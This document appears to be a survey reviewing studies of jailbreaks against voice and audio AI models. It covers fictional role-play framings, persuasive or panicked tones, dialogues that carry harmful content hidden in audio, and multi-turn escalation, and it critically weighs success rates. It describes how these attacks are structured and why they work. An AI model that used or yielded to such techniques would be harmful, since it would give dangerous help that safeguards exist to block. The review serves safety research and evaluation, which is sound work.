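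This result is about disguised requests. The same models refused plain requests at similar rates in text and speech, and Gemini 3 Pro was much safer in text when the attacker wanted passwords or card numbers. Whether text is the safer input therefore depends on the model and on what the attacker wants.

### When the words are harmless

A more basic limitation is that a transcript leaves out the speaker's voice, which can reveal a danger that the words don't. If a seven-year-old asks the question about the tablets, the words are the same as when an adult asks, but the right answer is to tell the child to fetch an adult.

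Wang and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. The first part contains requests with harmful wording. In the second, every request would be acceptable from a calm, sober adult, and only the sound gives a reason for caution. For example, a child asks how to change a ceiling light, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away, or an adult asks about violent films while a child babbles nearby. The models also got a general reminder that the speaker, delivery and background might matter.

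The researchers counted an answer as aware if it mentioned the relevant sound and then warned the user or refused. They also asked each model about the sound directly, for example whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of clips on which the model identified the sound, and the second is the share on which it gave an aware answer. For the last column, they gave three text models a written description of the sound and reported the safest result.

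| Reason for caution | GPT-4o-Audio (%) | Qwen3-Omni (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Text model told in writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 57.5 / 0.0 | 90.0 / 0.5 | 83.1 / 39.5 | 92.5 |
| Angry speaker | 26.7 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 64.3 / 16.3 | 88.8 |
| Slurred speech | 92.8 / 2.7 | 61.2 / 12.6 | 92.5 / 76.1 | 100.0 |
| Child in background | 39.1 / 0.0 | 91.5 / 0.5 | 84.5 / 42.5 | 99.5 |

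Qwen3-Omni identified a child's voice in nine clips out of ten but answered almost every child as it would an adult. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these failures come from how the model uses the sound, rather than from a failure to detect it. Their most convincing evidence is a version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers. It identified a child in the background only slightly more often (96.0% against 91.5%), but its awareness rose from 0.5% to 49.3%.

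The recognition scores probably overstate the models' ability a little. The clips came from the safety test and contain the relevant sound by design, so a model that tends to answer "child" would score well even if it were bad at telling children from adults. The awareness measure has a similar flaw, because a model that treated every caller as a child would get full marks for children but frustrate everyone else. Most of the audio was synthetic, with deliberately obvious cues, and real conversations may be harder.

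Wang and colleagues didn't run a cascade on these requests, but a basic one should score close to zero because it would receive only the harmless words. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4o-Audio gained almost nothing from hearing the audio, while Gemini 3 Pro gained a lot. The clearest gain came on requests about private matters, such as a pregnancy or a layoff, made while other people were talking in the background. Gemini 3 Pro warned the user or put off answering in 94.3% of these cases, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o-Audio.

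In another test, one person asked something innocent while a second, quieter voice asked for something dangerous. GPT-4o-Audio gave unsafe answers to 42 of the 552 mixtures. In 28 of those cases, about 5% of all the mixtures, it had answered safely when the dangerous request was played alone. This suggests overlapping speech can get round a refusal, but the count doesn't show the net effect because it leaves out any requests that got an unsafe answer alone and a safe one in the mixture. In a system that turns speech into text first, the outcome would depend on whether the transcriber dropped the quieter voice, wrote it down separately or ran the two together.

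### Can a hybrid get the best of both?

The last column of the table points to a compromise: keep the transcript, but add a written note about the sound. A separate detector could tell the text model that the speaker seems to be a child or that other people are in the room. If the detector is right with probability $d$, and the text model responds properly to a correct note with probability $a$, then ignoring lucky mistakes

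$$P(\text{aware answer}) = d \times a$$

Multiplying Gemini 3 Pro's recognition score for a child's voice by the best text result gives $0.831 \times 0.925$, or about 77%, compared with 39.5% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. This is only a rough estimate of what such a system could do. The text model in the experiment got notes that were always correct, and a real detector would sometimes label an adult as a child. The notes would also bring back some of the risks that a transcript removes, because the model could discriminate based on a written label instead of a voice.

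Describing the speaker's tone in writing doesn't guarantee a good response, either. Wang and colleagues tested requests in which a cheerful speaker described a disaster and pressed the model to share the mood. When the tone was described in writing, GPT-5.2 responded appropriately every time in English. Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 30% of cases, slightly less often than when it received the audio. Here again, the model's training mattered more than the form of the input.

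GPT-Live's hand-off to a text model makes it a different kind of hybrid. The hand-off could give an attacker two refusals to get past, but only on requests that the voice model passes on. Suppose the voice model fails to refuse a share $v$ of harmful requests. It answers a fraction $h$ of those itself and passes on the rest, and the text model answers a share $t$ of what it receives. The attack success rate is then

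$$v\,[\,h + (1-h)\,t\,]$$

If $v$ and $t$ are both 10% and the voice model handles half the requests itself, the rate is 5.5%, so the second model prevents a little under half of the failures. If the voice model handles 90%, the rate is 9.1%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a wording that gets past the first model is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Models from the same company may well share weaknesses, which would make the second check less effective.

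Safety also depends a lot on how the voice model words the request it passes to the text model. The text model may be more likely to refuse if a long, manipulative story is reduced to the bare request, but it has no reason to refuse if the voice model leaves out the worrying part. The voice model could mention that the caller sounds like a child, but the results for Qwen3-Omni show that a model can identify a child's voice and still not take it into account.

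The voice model then speaks the answer, and it may not check it carefully first. When Wang and colleagues tested models that use outside tools, the models refused far less often when harmful material arrived in a tool's output than when the user asked for it directly. A voice model that treats the text model's answers the same way would read the text model's mistakes aloud.

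## Why do stories, role-play and persuasion work when spoken?

Stories, role-play and persuasion work when spoken mostly for the same reason they work in writing. A story changes the wording of a harmful request, and a model that refuses a direct request will often answer the same request inside a story, whether it is spoken or typed. On some models a persuasive tone of voice adds to the effect, but far less than the story does. The best-known experiment, from May 2024, almost certainly tested a model that received only a transcript.

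### The CISPA experiment

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024), Shen, Wu and colleagues measured how well ChatGPT's voice mode resisted jailbreaks. OpenAI offered the voice mode only in the ChatGPT app at the time, so the researchers ran the tests by hand, using a laptop to play synthetic speech to a phone about 10 cm away in a quiet room. They held about 1,000 conversations this way over ten days.

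They used 30 questions, five from each of six areas that OpenAI's rules prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. Two of them judged whether each reply answered the question. They first asked the questions plainly. Then they put each question into five long jailbreaks that people had written for earlier versions of ChatGPT, and had the synthetic voice read out the whole text. Finally, they tried three short fictions of their own: a game, a film script and an invented world. In each, they gave the model a character to play and assured it that nothing bad was going on. They made the request in a second turn, after the model had replied.

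| How the researchers asked | Attempts | Answers to the forbidden question | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30 | 7 | 23.3 |
| Long written jailbreak, read aloud | 150 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Short fiction | 90 | 70 | 77.8 |

In Shen and colleagues' tests, the fictions raised the success rate from 0.233 for the plain question to 0.778, a little more than threefold. Their abstract gives the improvement as 0.033 to 0.778, which is more than twentyfold, but 0.033 is the rate for the long jailbreaks. The plain question is the fair baseline, because nobody who wanted an answer would choose a method that works worse than simply asking. The effect is still large, and it held in Chinese, where the game succeeded on 22 of 30 questions and plain asking on nine.

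Success varied by subject. Fictional framing worked in 14 of 15 attempts about fraud but only 7 of 15 about pornography, and the model still refused to help make a chemical weapon. The standard for success also seems to have been fairly low. One of the printed successes is a plan for robbing a bank. It answers the question but wouldn't help a robber much, because it consists of steps familiar from heist films, such as recruiting a getaway driver and choosing a quiet hour.

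### Which ChatGPT was it?

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it demonstrated a single model that took in and produced speech directly, but it didn't release that capability to the public that day. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) states that OpenAI was releasing text and image inputs and text outputs, and that a new Voice Mode would follow in the coming weeks. The *ChatGPT release notes* for the same day also state that only the text and image capabilities had been released.

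The app was confusing because it displayed the "4o" label and had a voice button that still ran the older chain of three models. Willison (2024) explained this on 15 May in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*. The next day OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app saying that the new Voice Mode was coming soon.

On 19 May, OpenAI was still only planning to give paying users access to advanced Voice Mode (*How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, 2024). In late June, it had not yet started a trial with a small group, according to a statement reprinted by 9to5Google (2024). The rollout began on 30 July, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024) reports.

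Shen and colleagues released their paper in May and used a normal ChatGPT Plus subscription. They describe GPT-4o as a model that interprets sound directly, but the system on their phones was almost certainly a cascaded pipeline.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a spoken story doesn't need help from the voice, because the story worked after a transcriber had removed the voice. It isn't evidence about speech-native models. The researchers also found that the plain questions had identical success rates in three synthetic voices (one neutral, one female and one male) and concluded that the choice of voice had no effect, but a cascade would be expected to give that result anyway.

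The result is also out of date for OpenAI's models, which refused nearly all of these prompts in the *AHELM* retest.

### Why the long jailbreaks failed

Jailbreaks written for typing were poorly suited to conversation. They averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to read aloud, while the short fictions averaged 25 words and took eight seconds. The app treated a long enough pause as the end of the user's turn, and the long jailbreaks had many pauses between sentences. In one published example, ChatGPT replied to the opening remark and never received the forbidden question.

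That protection was an accident of the turn detector. A full-duplex model might let a patient attacker finish.

Interruptions don't explain every failure, because most of the long jailbreaks got a short refusal even when the researchers attached a harmless question, such as a simple sum. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had an undisclosed safeguard that recognised known jailbreaks. This would also explain why the long jailbreaks did worse than plain questions.

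The researchers chose these jailbreaks because the jailbreaks had worked on the text versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they report no control test of typing them into GPT-4o. If GPT-4o would also have refused them in writing, speech had little to do with their failure when spoken.

Chen and colleagues argue that text jailbreaks are guaranteed to carry over to speech in a cascade, since the language model receives text either way. The CISPA experiment shows that this holds only if the model receives the whole text and the jailbreak already works on that model.

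### What each part of the story does

Shen and colleagues tested which parts of the game mattered. They tried it without the assurance that nothing bad was happening, without the character, and without either the character or the game. They also tried delivering everything in one turn instead of two.

| Version of the game | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Complete, in two turns | 22 |
| Complete, in one turn | 18 |
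| Without the assurance | 16 |
| Without the character | 14 |
| Only the request, reworded as an instruction | 9 |
| Plain question, for comparison | 7 |

Every piece of the attack seems to help, but the game still worked about half the time without the character, so the researchers go too far in calling every piece indispensable. The numbers are also small, and the published rates are consistent with a single attempt per question, so a repeat could easily give a different count. The gap between nine and 22 is convincing, but the gap between 18 and 22 could well be chance, and it is the only evidence for splitting the attack into two turns.

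The pieces of the game also mattered more for some subjects than for others. For hate speech, rewording the question as an instruction got answers to four of the five questions, and the full game did no better. For illegal activity, the instruction alone got no answers, while the full game got four.

The researchers also tried other writing techniques, including telling the story in the third person and claiming a good purpose for the information. They printed one success for each, which shows that these techniques can work but not how often. Asking a related, answerable question before the request raised the success rate for pornography from two of five questions (40%) to three (60%).

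Pretending can get a model to give harmful instructions that would work just as well outside the game. None of these experiments looked inside the model, but the way developers train refusals suggests an explanation. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but also to play games and help with scripts, because most people who ask for those things mean no harm. A harmful request inside a game resembles both the requests the model learned to refuse and the ones it learned to help with, so whether it refuses depends on the details. If the model has already agreed to play, it has been acting as a cooperative character, and continuing the conversation plausibly means staying cooperative.

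The effect extends beyond ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues found that role-play raised the average success rate of spoken attacks on ten open models from 7.1% to 37.6%.

### What does the voice add?

There is good reason to expect a story that works in text to work aloud. The inequality described earlier limits how far a jailbreak's success rate can fall when it is spoken, provided the model's internal representations of speech and text are close enough. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, text jailbreaks read out by a synthetic voice did about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. They remained effective when the attacker could use only audio.

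A close match also prevents speech from being much *more* effective than text. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask whether speech is more effective in practice. They argue that models, somewhat like people, become more compliant when they hear a confident or friendly voice.

Yu and colleagues' headline figure is a 98.26% attack success rate on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The experiment compared audio with audio, although they describe the result in the abstract as well above "text-only baselines". A program refined each of 520 harmful requests over 30 rounds and turned the results into speech. With a standard synthetic voice, this already succeeded 89.61% of the time. Keeping the most successful delivery style from each round raised the rate to 98.26%, a gain of less than nine percentage points. The researchers say they kept the attack budget the same, but choosing the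 best of several styles in every round looks like a best-of-N advantage.

A more useful part of the paper uses an existing text jailbreak that nests one story inside another and has characters with authority pass on the instructions. The researchers typed it, had a synthetic voice read it neutrally, and then had the voice perform it in five styles, including commanding, warm and playful ones. They also tested the requests without a story, in a neutral voice and an urgent one. The table collects their results on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

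| Condition | GPT-4o Realtime (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request, neutral voice | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Bare request, urgent voice | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Story, typed | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| Story, neutral voice | 47.3 | 88.0 |
| Story, five styles (lowest to highest) | 56.3–66.7 | 84.0–88.3 |

Stories, role-play and persuasion work when spoken mainly because of their wording. Putting the request inside a story raised the spoken success rate by 46 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 84 on Gemini. An urgent tone without a story added about one point. Yu and colleagues describe that as an increase of up to 30%, which is true of Gemini in relative terms, but Gemini still refused or failed to help with more than 94% of the requests.

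Tone did matter for GPT-4o once the story was in place, adding 9 to 19 points. So a persuasive delivery may help when the wording has already brought a model close to answering, and do almost nothing otherwise. Tone gave no consistent gain on Gemini, perhaps because the story had left so few refusals to overcome.

The effect of speech itself, in a neutral voice, is harder to establish. The paper gives results on three sets of requests, and the table below shows their simple average.

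| Model | Story, typed (%) | Story, neutral voice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42.5 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.5 | 61.5 |

Two models became slightly easier to jailbreak in speech, and one, Qwen2.5-Omni, became much harder. That isn't a safety success, because the model actually refused in only 13.1% of the failed spoken attacks. In the rest, it stopped too early, repeated itself, or did both.

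The small rises for the other two models are uncertain. On the largest set of requests, Gemini's rate with a neutral voice is 84.0% in one part of the paper and 88.0% in another, for what should be the same test. The typed rate, 86.2%, falls between the two, so it is unclear whether speech helped or hurt the attacker.

The researchers also ran two smaller checks with different audio and found no advantage for neutral speech in either. When people read 20 requests aloud, GPT-4o answered nine of them, compared with ten when they were typed, while Gemini answered 12 both ways. With 50 requests in another company's synthetic voice, GPT-4o answered 46% when typed and 44% when spoken, and Gemini answered 76% both ways.

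*VoxSafeBench* suggests the opposite, if anything, because its disguised requests, which included role-play, worked better in text than in speech on four of the five models compared earlier. Together, these results suggest that an attacker with a story that works has little reason to read it aloud in an ordinary voice, unless the system accepts only speech, as a phone line may.

### Putting the harmful words in other people's mouths

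A spoken framing can also involve more than one speaker. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful instructions as two-person conversations and synthetic voices to perform them. They gave a model each recording along with a typed question that looked innocent by itself but referred to something in the conversation. The harmful content was all in the audio, so a filter that reads only the typed question would miss it.

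These dialogues are part of a collection called SACRED-Bench. Across 717 of them, the attack success rate was 53.7% against GPT-4o and 63.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 61.4% for Kimi-Audio to 96.5% for Qwen2-Audio.

The paper's headline figure, 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, also includes two tests of whether models recognize harmful audio. The researchers mixed innocent speech with harmful speech or with sounds such as those of violence, and asked questions like whether the recording was suitable for a five-year-old. A model failed if it approved the recording. That is a bad mistake for a system that screens audio, but it isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here because it doesn't give an attacker a harmful answer.

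Splitting the attack between a recorded dialogue and a typed question succeeded 78.6% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 65.0% for harmful speech alone and 58.0% for typing the harmful instruction directly. The researchers attribute the gain to combining text and audio. But they didn't test a typed version of the dialogue with the same question, so the gain may come from the conversational wording instead.

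The 58.0% is also odd because in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, the same model gave harmful answers to only about 0.1% of typed harmful questions. The two studies used different requests and judges, but a difference this large suggests that SACRED-Bench contains milder requests or counts more answers as harmful. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded its own answers, although the researchers checked its grading against a human and a second model.

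They also trained a guard model, SALMONN-Guard, to examine the audio and text together, and it cut the success rate on the dialogues to 14.1%. It raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, but the researchers designed those as controls for the mixed-audio tests. How often it would block an innocent conversation between two people remains unknown.

### Escalation and pressure over several turns

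Persuasion usually takes more than one sentence. An attacker can start with innocent questions and gradually approach the forbidden one, or claim authority and insist that the matter is urgent until the assistant gives in. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) automated both approaches. GPT-4o played the attacker in conversations of up to ten turns, with 200 harmful goals and six target models, and GPT-5.2 judged the replies.

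Each conversation took place once entirely in text and once with the format changing between turns, using whichever of text, synthetic speech, pictures of text and video the model accepted. Two of the six models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, couldn't take audio in this test. The table shows how often the other four gave a full harmful answer.

| Model | Plain typed request (%) | Escalation, text / mixed (%) | Pressure, text / mixed (%) |
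|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5 | 50 / 39 | 31 / 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 27 / 26 | 9 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.5 | 20 / 20 | 72 / 65 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.0 | 34 / 28 | 25 / 18 |

Changing the format did not reliably help the attacker. Across all six models, none of the 24 statistical comparisons clearly favoured changing the format, and six favoured plain text. This fits the other evidence that the words matter more than the format. However, the experiment never ran a whole conversation in speech, and it mixed audio turns with images and video, so it can't isolate the effect of speech.

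Pressure affected models very differently. Qwen2.5-Omni complied on 72% of the goals in text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no full answers, fewer than it gave to direct requests. Escalation worked at least sometimes on every model but tended to produce incomplete answers. Averaged over all six models in text, it got a full answer for 29% of goals, or 73% counting incomplete but usable answers.

Some of this success could come from having ten turns instead of one. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 6.5% chance of answering any plain request, ten independent tries would succeed up to 49% of the time ($1-0.935^{10}$), about the same as with escalation. The true figure for repetition is probably much lower, but the researchers didn't measure it. For Qwen2.5-Omni the same calculation gives at most 5%, so persuasion must have contributed to the success there.

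The most effective method in text relied on single messages. The attacker wrote a message, saw how the judge scored the reply, and rewrote the message from scratch, up to ten times, sending each version in a new conversation so that the target had no memory of earlier attempts. This got full answers for 75% of goals on average. A caller who hangs up and tries a new story may therefore do better than one who stays on the line and argues, but nobody has yet compared the two in spoken calls.

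The judge also assessed each reply without seeing earlier turns. If a model revealed a dangerous procedure in several harmless-looking pieces, the attack would count as a failure, so the figures for escalation may be too low. Feng and colleagues cite separate work on speech models in which prolonged deception gradually weakened the models' safety training.

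## Does tone of voice change what a model will answer?

Tone of voice can change a model's answer to identical words, but researchers have measured very different effects. In one experiment, a panicked voice raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 40%. In another, on the same model, a frightened voice made no difference. On models that reliably refuse harmful requests, changing only the tone has usually changed the attack success rate by a few percentage points at most.

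### One script, six deliveries

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, tested an attack they call PJ-Break, which keeps the words of a request fixed and changes only how a synthetic voice says them. They took 100 harmful requests from public collections and had Microsoft's text-to-speech software say each one in six styles: neutral, panicked, angry, fast, whispered and commanding. They set every recording to the same overall loudness, so an angry voice couldn't work just by being louder. They dropped five requests because of transcript mismatches, poor audio or duplication, leaving 95.

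Three automatic judges rated the answers: the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and a keyword-matching program. An answer counted as harmful if at least two judges rated it harmful and it contained more than 50 tokens of real content, not counting any refusal. On a sample of 200 answers, the judges mostly agreed with the majority of three human annotators.

The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio.

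| Delivery | Words per minute | Pitch variation (neutral = 1) | Harmful answers out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 150 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Panic | 185 | 2.4 | 38 |
| Anger | 175 | 1.8 | 35 |
| Fast | 235 | 1.1 | 32 |
| Command | 140 | 0.9 | 29 |
| Whisper | 120 | 0.4 | 28 |
| Any of the six | – | – | 44 |

Each delivery got one try per request, so extra attempts can't explain the jump from 4 to 38. Panic worked best, but every non-neutral delivery worked, including the fastest and the slowest. A small test with human speakers gave a similar rate for panic.

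The commanding delivery is the least reliable comparison. Qian and Li used a female voice for the other five deliveries, but it couldn't go low enough to sound commanding, so they switched to a male voice. The 29 harmful answers could come from the tone, the change of voice or both.

### Some requests fail in almost any tone

If tone worked like a fresh roll of the dice, an attacker could keep changing it until something worked. The results for Qwen2-Audio suggest otherwise. Suppose that the neutral, panicked, angry and fast versions failed independently of one another. They failed on 91, 57, 60 and 63 of the 95 requests, so the share of requests on which at least one succeeded would be

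$$1-\frac{91}{95}\times\frac{57}{95}\times\frac{60}{95}\times\frac{63}{95}\approx 0.76$$

Together, the five deliveries in the female voice succeeded on 40 requests, or 42%, rather than the 83% expected with the whisper added. Panic alone succeeded on 38 of those requests, so the other four deliveries added two.

The same requests tended to work whatever the tone. In the female voice, 40 of the 95 requests worked in at least one tone. Anger worked on 35 of those, speed on 32 and whispering on 28. An attacker who has failed with panic would therefore gain very little by trying anger next. Switching to the male commanding voice added four requests, but it's unclear from the experiment whether the tone or the speaker made the difference.

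The subject of the request may matter too. Ten of 15 requests about self-harm and 10 of 17 about illegal activities succeeded with at least one of the six deliveries, compared with only 4 of 14 involving hate speech. These groups are small, so the exact ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

### Does tone alone work on GPT-4o?

Qian and Li also tested the audio preview of GPT-4o, which gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests in at least one of the six deliveries. They compare this 15.8% with 2.1% for a neutral voice, but they tried each request only once in the neutral voice. Six independent tries at 2.1% each would succeed on up to $1-0.979^6$, or about 12%, of requests, so repetition could explain much of the increase. Separate rates for panic, anger and the other deliveries would settle this, but Qian and Li don't give them for GPT-4o.

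Yu and colleagues found almost no effect when they changed only the tone. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests when they were typed, and to 6% when they were spoken in either a neutral or an authoritative voice. Similarly, in their other test of plain requests, an urgent voice added about one percentage point on both GPT-4o and Gemini.

Tone had a larger effect when combined with a fictional story. On GPT-4o, the five delivery styles added 5 to 9 points on average across three sets of requests. The best results, gains of 9 to 19 points, came from only one of those sets. On the smallest set, the effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6.

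Qwen2.5-Omni seemed more sensitive, with average gains of 13 to 15 points over a neutral reading of the story. But most of the failed attacks on it had ended in repetition or a reply that stopped too early, rather than a refusal, so an expressive voice may simply have helped the model finish its answer.

### Emotional voices or emotional words?

Frightened people usually change their words as well as their tone. To separate the two effects, Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative wording to the requests and had the software read them in a flat voice. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 11 of these 95 requests, compared with four when both the words and the voice were neutral. It gave 44 harmful answers when neutral words were read in an emotional voice, and 48 when the emotional voice was combined with the added wording. The difference between 44 and 48 could well be due to chance.

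Qian and Li conclude that the voice matters much more than the wording. But the count of 44 for the emotional voice equals the total for the best of six deliveries, so the emotional voice may have had more tries than the emotional wording. Their conclusion still holds for this model, because the panicked delivery alone succeeded on 38 requests with one try each.

In a different experiment, rewriting requests to convey emotion was more effective overall than speaking them in an emotional voice. *StyleBreak*, a paper by Li, Zhou and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2026, tested four open models on 200 harmful requests. GPT-4 rewrote each request to sound, for example, sad or fearful. Separately, text-to-speech software spoke the original words while imitating the emotion in a short reference recording. The emotional voice raised the attack success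 rate by 9.1 percentage points on average. Ultravox, however, responded much more to the voice than to the rewriting.

They then combined the two, allowing three tries per request. The table shows the attack success rate as they added each part.

| Attack | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) | MERaLiON (%) | Ultravox (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Emotional wording | 15.3 | 7.0 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
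| Emotional wording and random voice styles | 17.2 | 9.6 | 35.1 | 14.8 |
| Emotional wording and styles chosen for each request | 30.5 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 16.9 |

Randomly varying the speaker's age, gender and emotion added only two points on Qwen2-Audio, compared with the 36 points that panic added in PJ-Break. The random variations made a bigger difference on MERaLiON and Ultravox.

For the last row, Li and colleagues trained a small network to pick an emotion, age and gender for each request, because a trial with six requests and 20 styles had suggested that the most effective style varied by request. The network helped most on the two Qwen models. It chose the emotion of both the wording and the voice, so some of the gain may have come from the wording.

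This differs from PJ-Break, where a single tone worked on nearly every request that any tone worked on. When Qian and Li ran their own version of StyleBreak on Qwen2-Audio with six tries, it succeeded on 27 of the 95 requests, fewer than a panicked tone did with one try.

### The same model, with almost no effect

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded 520 harmful requests in a neutral synthetic voice and in five emotions, each at three intensities, for a total of 8,320 recordings. Each request's words and the speaker's characteristics stayed the same. At least three people checked each recording, and the researchers remade it until everyone agreed on the emotion and its strength.

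They tested ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the share of harmful answers for six of them.

| Model | Neutral (%) | Angry (%) | Disgusted (%) | Fearful (%) | Happy (%) | Sad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
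| SALMONN-7B | 34.2 | 22.3 | 28.1 | 21.7 | 32.2 | 30.2 |
| SALMONN-13B | 72.9 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 |

The most dangerous emotion varied by model. SALMONN-7B gave the most harmful answers to the neutral voice, so any emotion made an attack on it less likely to work. Among the models that refused well, the gap between the best and worst emotion was at most five points.

The results for Qwen2-Audio are hard to reconcile with PJ-Break. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a fearful voice got harmful answers 1.5% of the time, the same as a neutral one, while Qian and Li's panicked voice succeeded 40% of the time. The two teams used different text-to-speech software, and an actor's fear differs from a software preset for panic. Their requests also only partly overlapped, and Feng and colleagues included a typed instruction to respond to the speech. Any of these differences could matter,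 but none obviously explains such a large gap.

Of the two, the study by Feng and colleagues is the better guide to emotional speech in general. It has many more recordings, people confirmed the emotions in them, and the recordings are public. Qian and Li have withheld their data and code to prevent misuse, so their much larger effect is difficult to check. Their result shows that some unusual ways of speaking may get past this model's refusals, but not that frightened callers usually will.

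### Is moderate emotion the most effective?

Feng and colleagues also report that medium-strength emotion is often more dangerous than strong emotion. They compared mild, medium and strong versions of the emotion that had worked best on each model. The medium version had the highest rate on five of the ten models, the mild version on two and the strong version on two. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was the same at all three strengths.

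Some of those differences are only a few answers. For example, DeSTA2.5-Audio gave six harmful answers to requests spoken with mild fear, seven with medium fear and three with strong fear, out of 520 each. The largest differences went against the rule. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 16.9% of requests in a very angry voice, compared with 3.7% in a moderately angry one. SALMONN-13B was safest with medium disgust. These results give little basis for advising developers to worry about one strength of emotion more than another.

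In the later survey by Feng and colleagues, a best-of-20 search over voices succeeded often, but this is little evidence that tone has a larger effect, because most of the recordings were translated requests. Only 283 of the 2,000 were in English, including the 100 plain ones.

### Age and gender

Li and colleagues found that the apparent speaker mattered as well as the emotion. For the same words, they reported attack success rates 13.3% higher for elderly voices than for children's, and 8.3% higher for male voices than for female ones. All four models showed the same trends. Li and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious with higher-pitched voices.

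It would be good if models were more careful with children, but a higher pitch probably doesn't make them more careful. In PJ-Break, the panicked voice was higher-pitched than the neutral one and far more effective at jailbreaking models.

A newer experiment found no such difference on Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the four models in *StyleBreak*. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested assistants for smart glasses by pairing spoken requests with short videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. They gave the model 290 requests in five synthetic voices: a girl, a boy, two women and a man. The share of unsafe responses stayed between 68.3% and 72.1%. (The rate is so high partly because many of the requests concern everyday harms, such as secretly recording someone, rather than weapons or drugs.)

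Male voices got unsafe responses 0.5 percentage points more often than female ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 2.6. The child and adult voices didn't differ reliably either. Even for requests that could hurt the person asking, both child voices got unsafe responses 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% to 80.6% for the adult voices.

Han and colleagues didn't test elderly voices, so they can't rule out that part of Li and colleagues' result. They also tested only one model. But they used the same requests for every voice, and used enough of them to detect an eight-point gender gap on that model if one existed.

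### Why would tone weaken a refusal?

One explanation is that models refuse less reliably when the audio is unusual. Developers may train a model to refuse mostly with typed requests and calm, clear speech. A whispered request then differs from anything the model was trained to refuse. The model can still follow the request, because it was trained to follow instructions on much more varied material. This would explain why every delivery except the neutral one succeeded in PJ-Break, even though whispering and fast speech have little in common. It would also explain why the effect depends so much on the recordings and the model.

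Models may also have learned to comply with requests that sound urgent. People who sound desperate usually need help quickly, and a model trained on human conversation could learn to give it. Qian and Li suggest this as a reason for the high success rate on self-harm requests, where a distressed voice might resemble a crisis call. But requests about illegal activities succeeded nearly as often, and a slow whisper worked almost as well as a panicked voice. Urgent wording also had a much smaller effect than any of the unusual voices, which would be odd if urgency were the cause.

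To defer to an urgent speaker, a model must also detect the urgency in their voice, and models can miss vocal cues. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) attributes unsafe answers given to children to models' lack of awareness of such cues. That finding concerns whether a voice makes models more careful, though, and urgency might still make them less careful.

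Recognition errors could also affect the results. A badly misheard request would normally lead to a harmless answer, which the judges wouldn't count. A smaller error could help the attacker, for example if the model understood the subject but missed the word that would have triggered a refusal. Qian and Li guarded against this by removing requests with a word error rate of 5% or more. In a request of up to 20 words, a single mistake reaches that limit, so the remaining recordings should have been very clear to a transcriber, though Qwen2-Audio may not have understood them equally well.

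MiniCPM-o's response to anger suggests that tone can disrupt a model without making it fully compliant. The share of its replies with no refusal phrase rose from 5.2% for a neutral voice to 23.7% for an angry one, while harmful answers rose only from 3.3% to 8.0%. Most of the additional replies without a refusal phrase were therefore not harmful. The model may have misunderstood the request or answered it vaguely.

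### Looking inside Qwen2-Audio

Qian and Li looked for signs of the effect in Qwen2-Audio's internal states, using a separate set of 200 examples. They calculated the model's average state when it refuses, then measured how closely other states matched it, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. At layer 14, the similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.65 when the voice became emotional.

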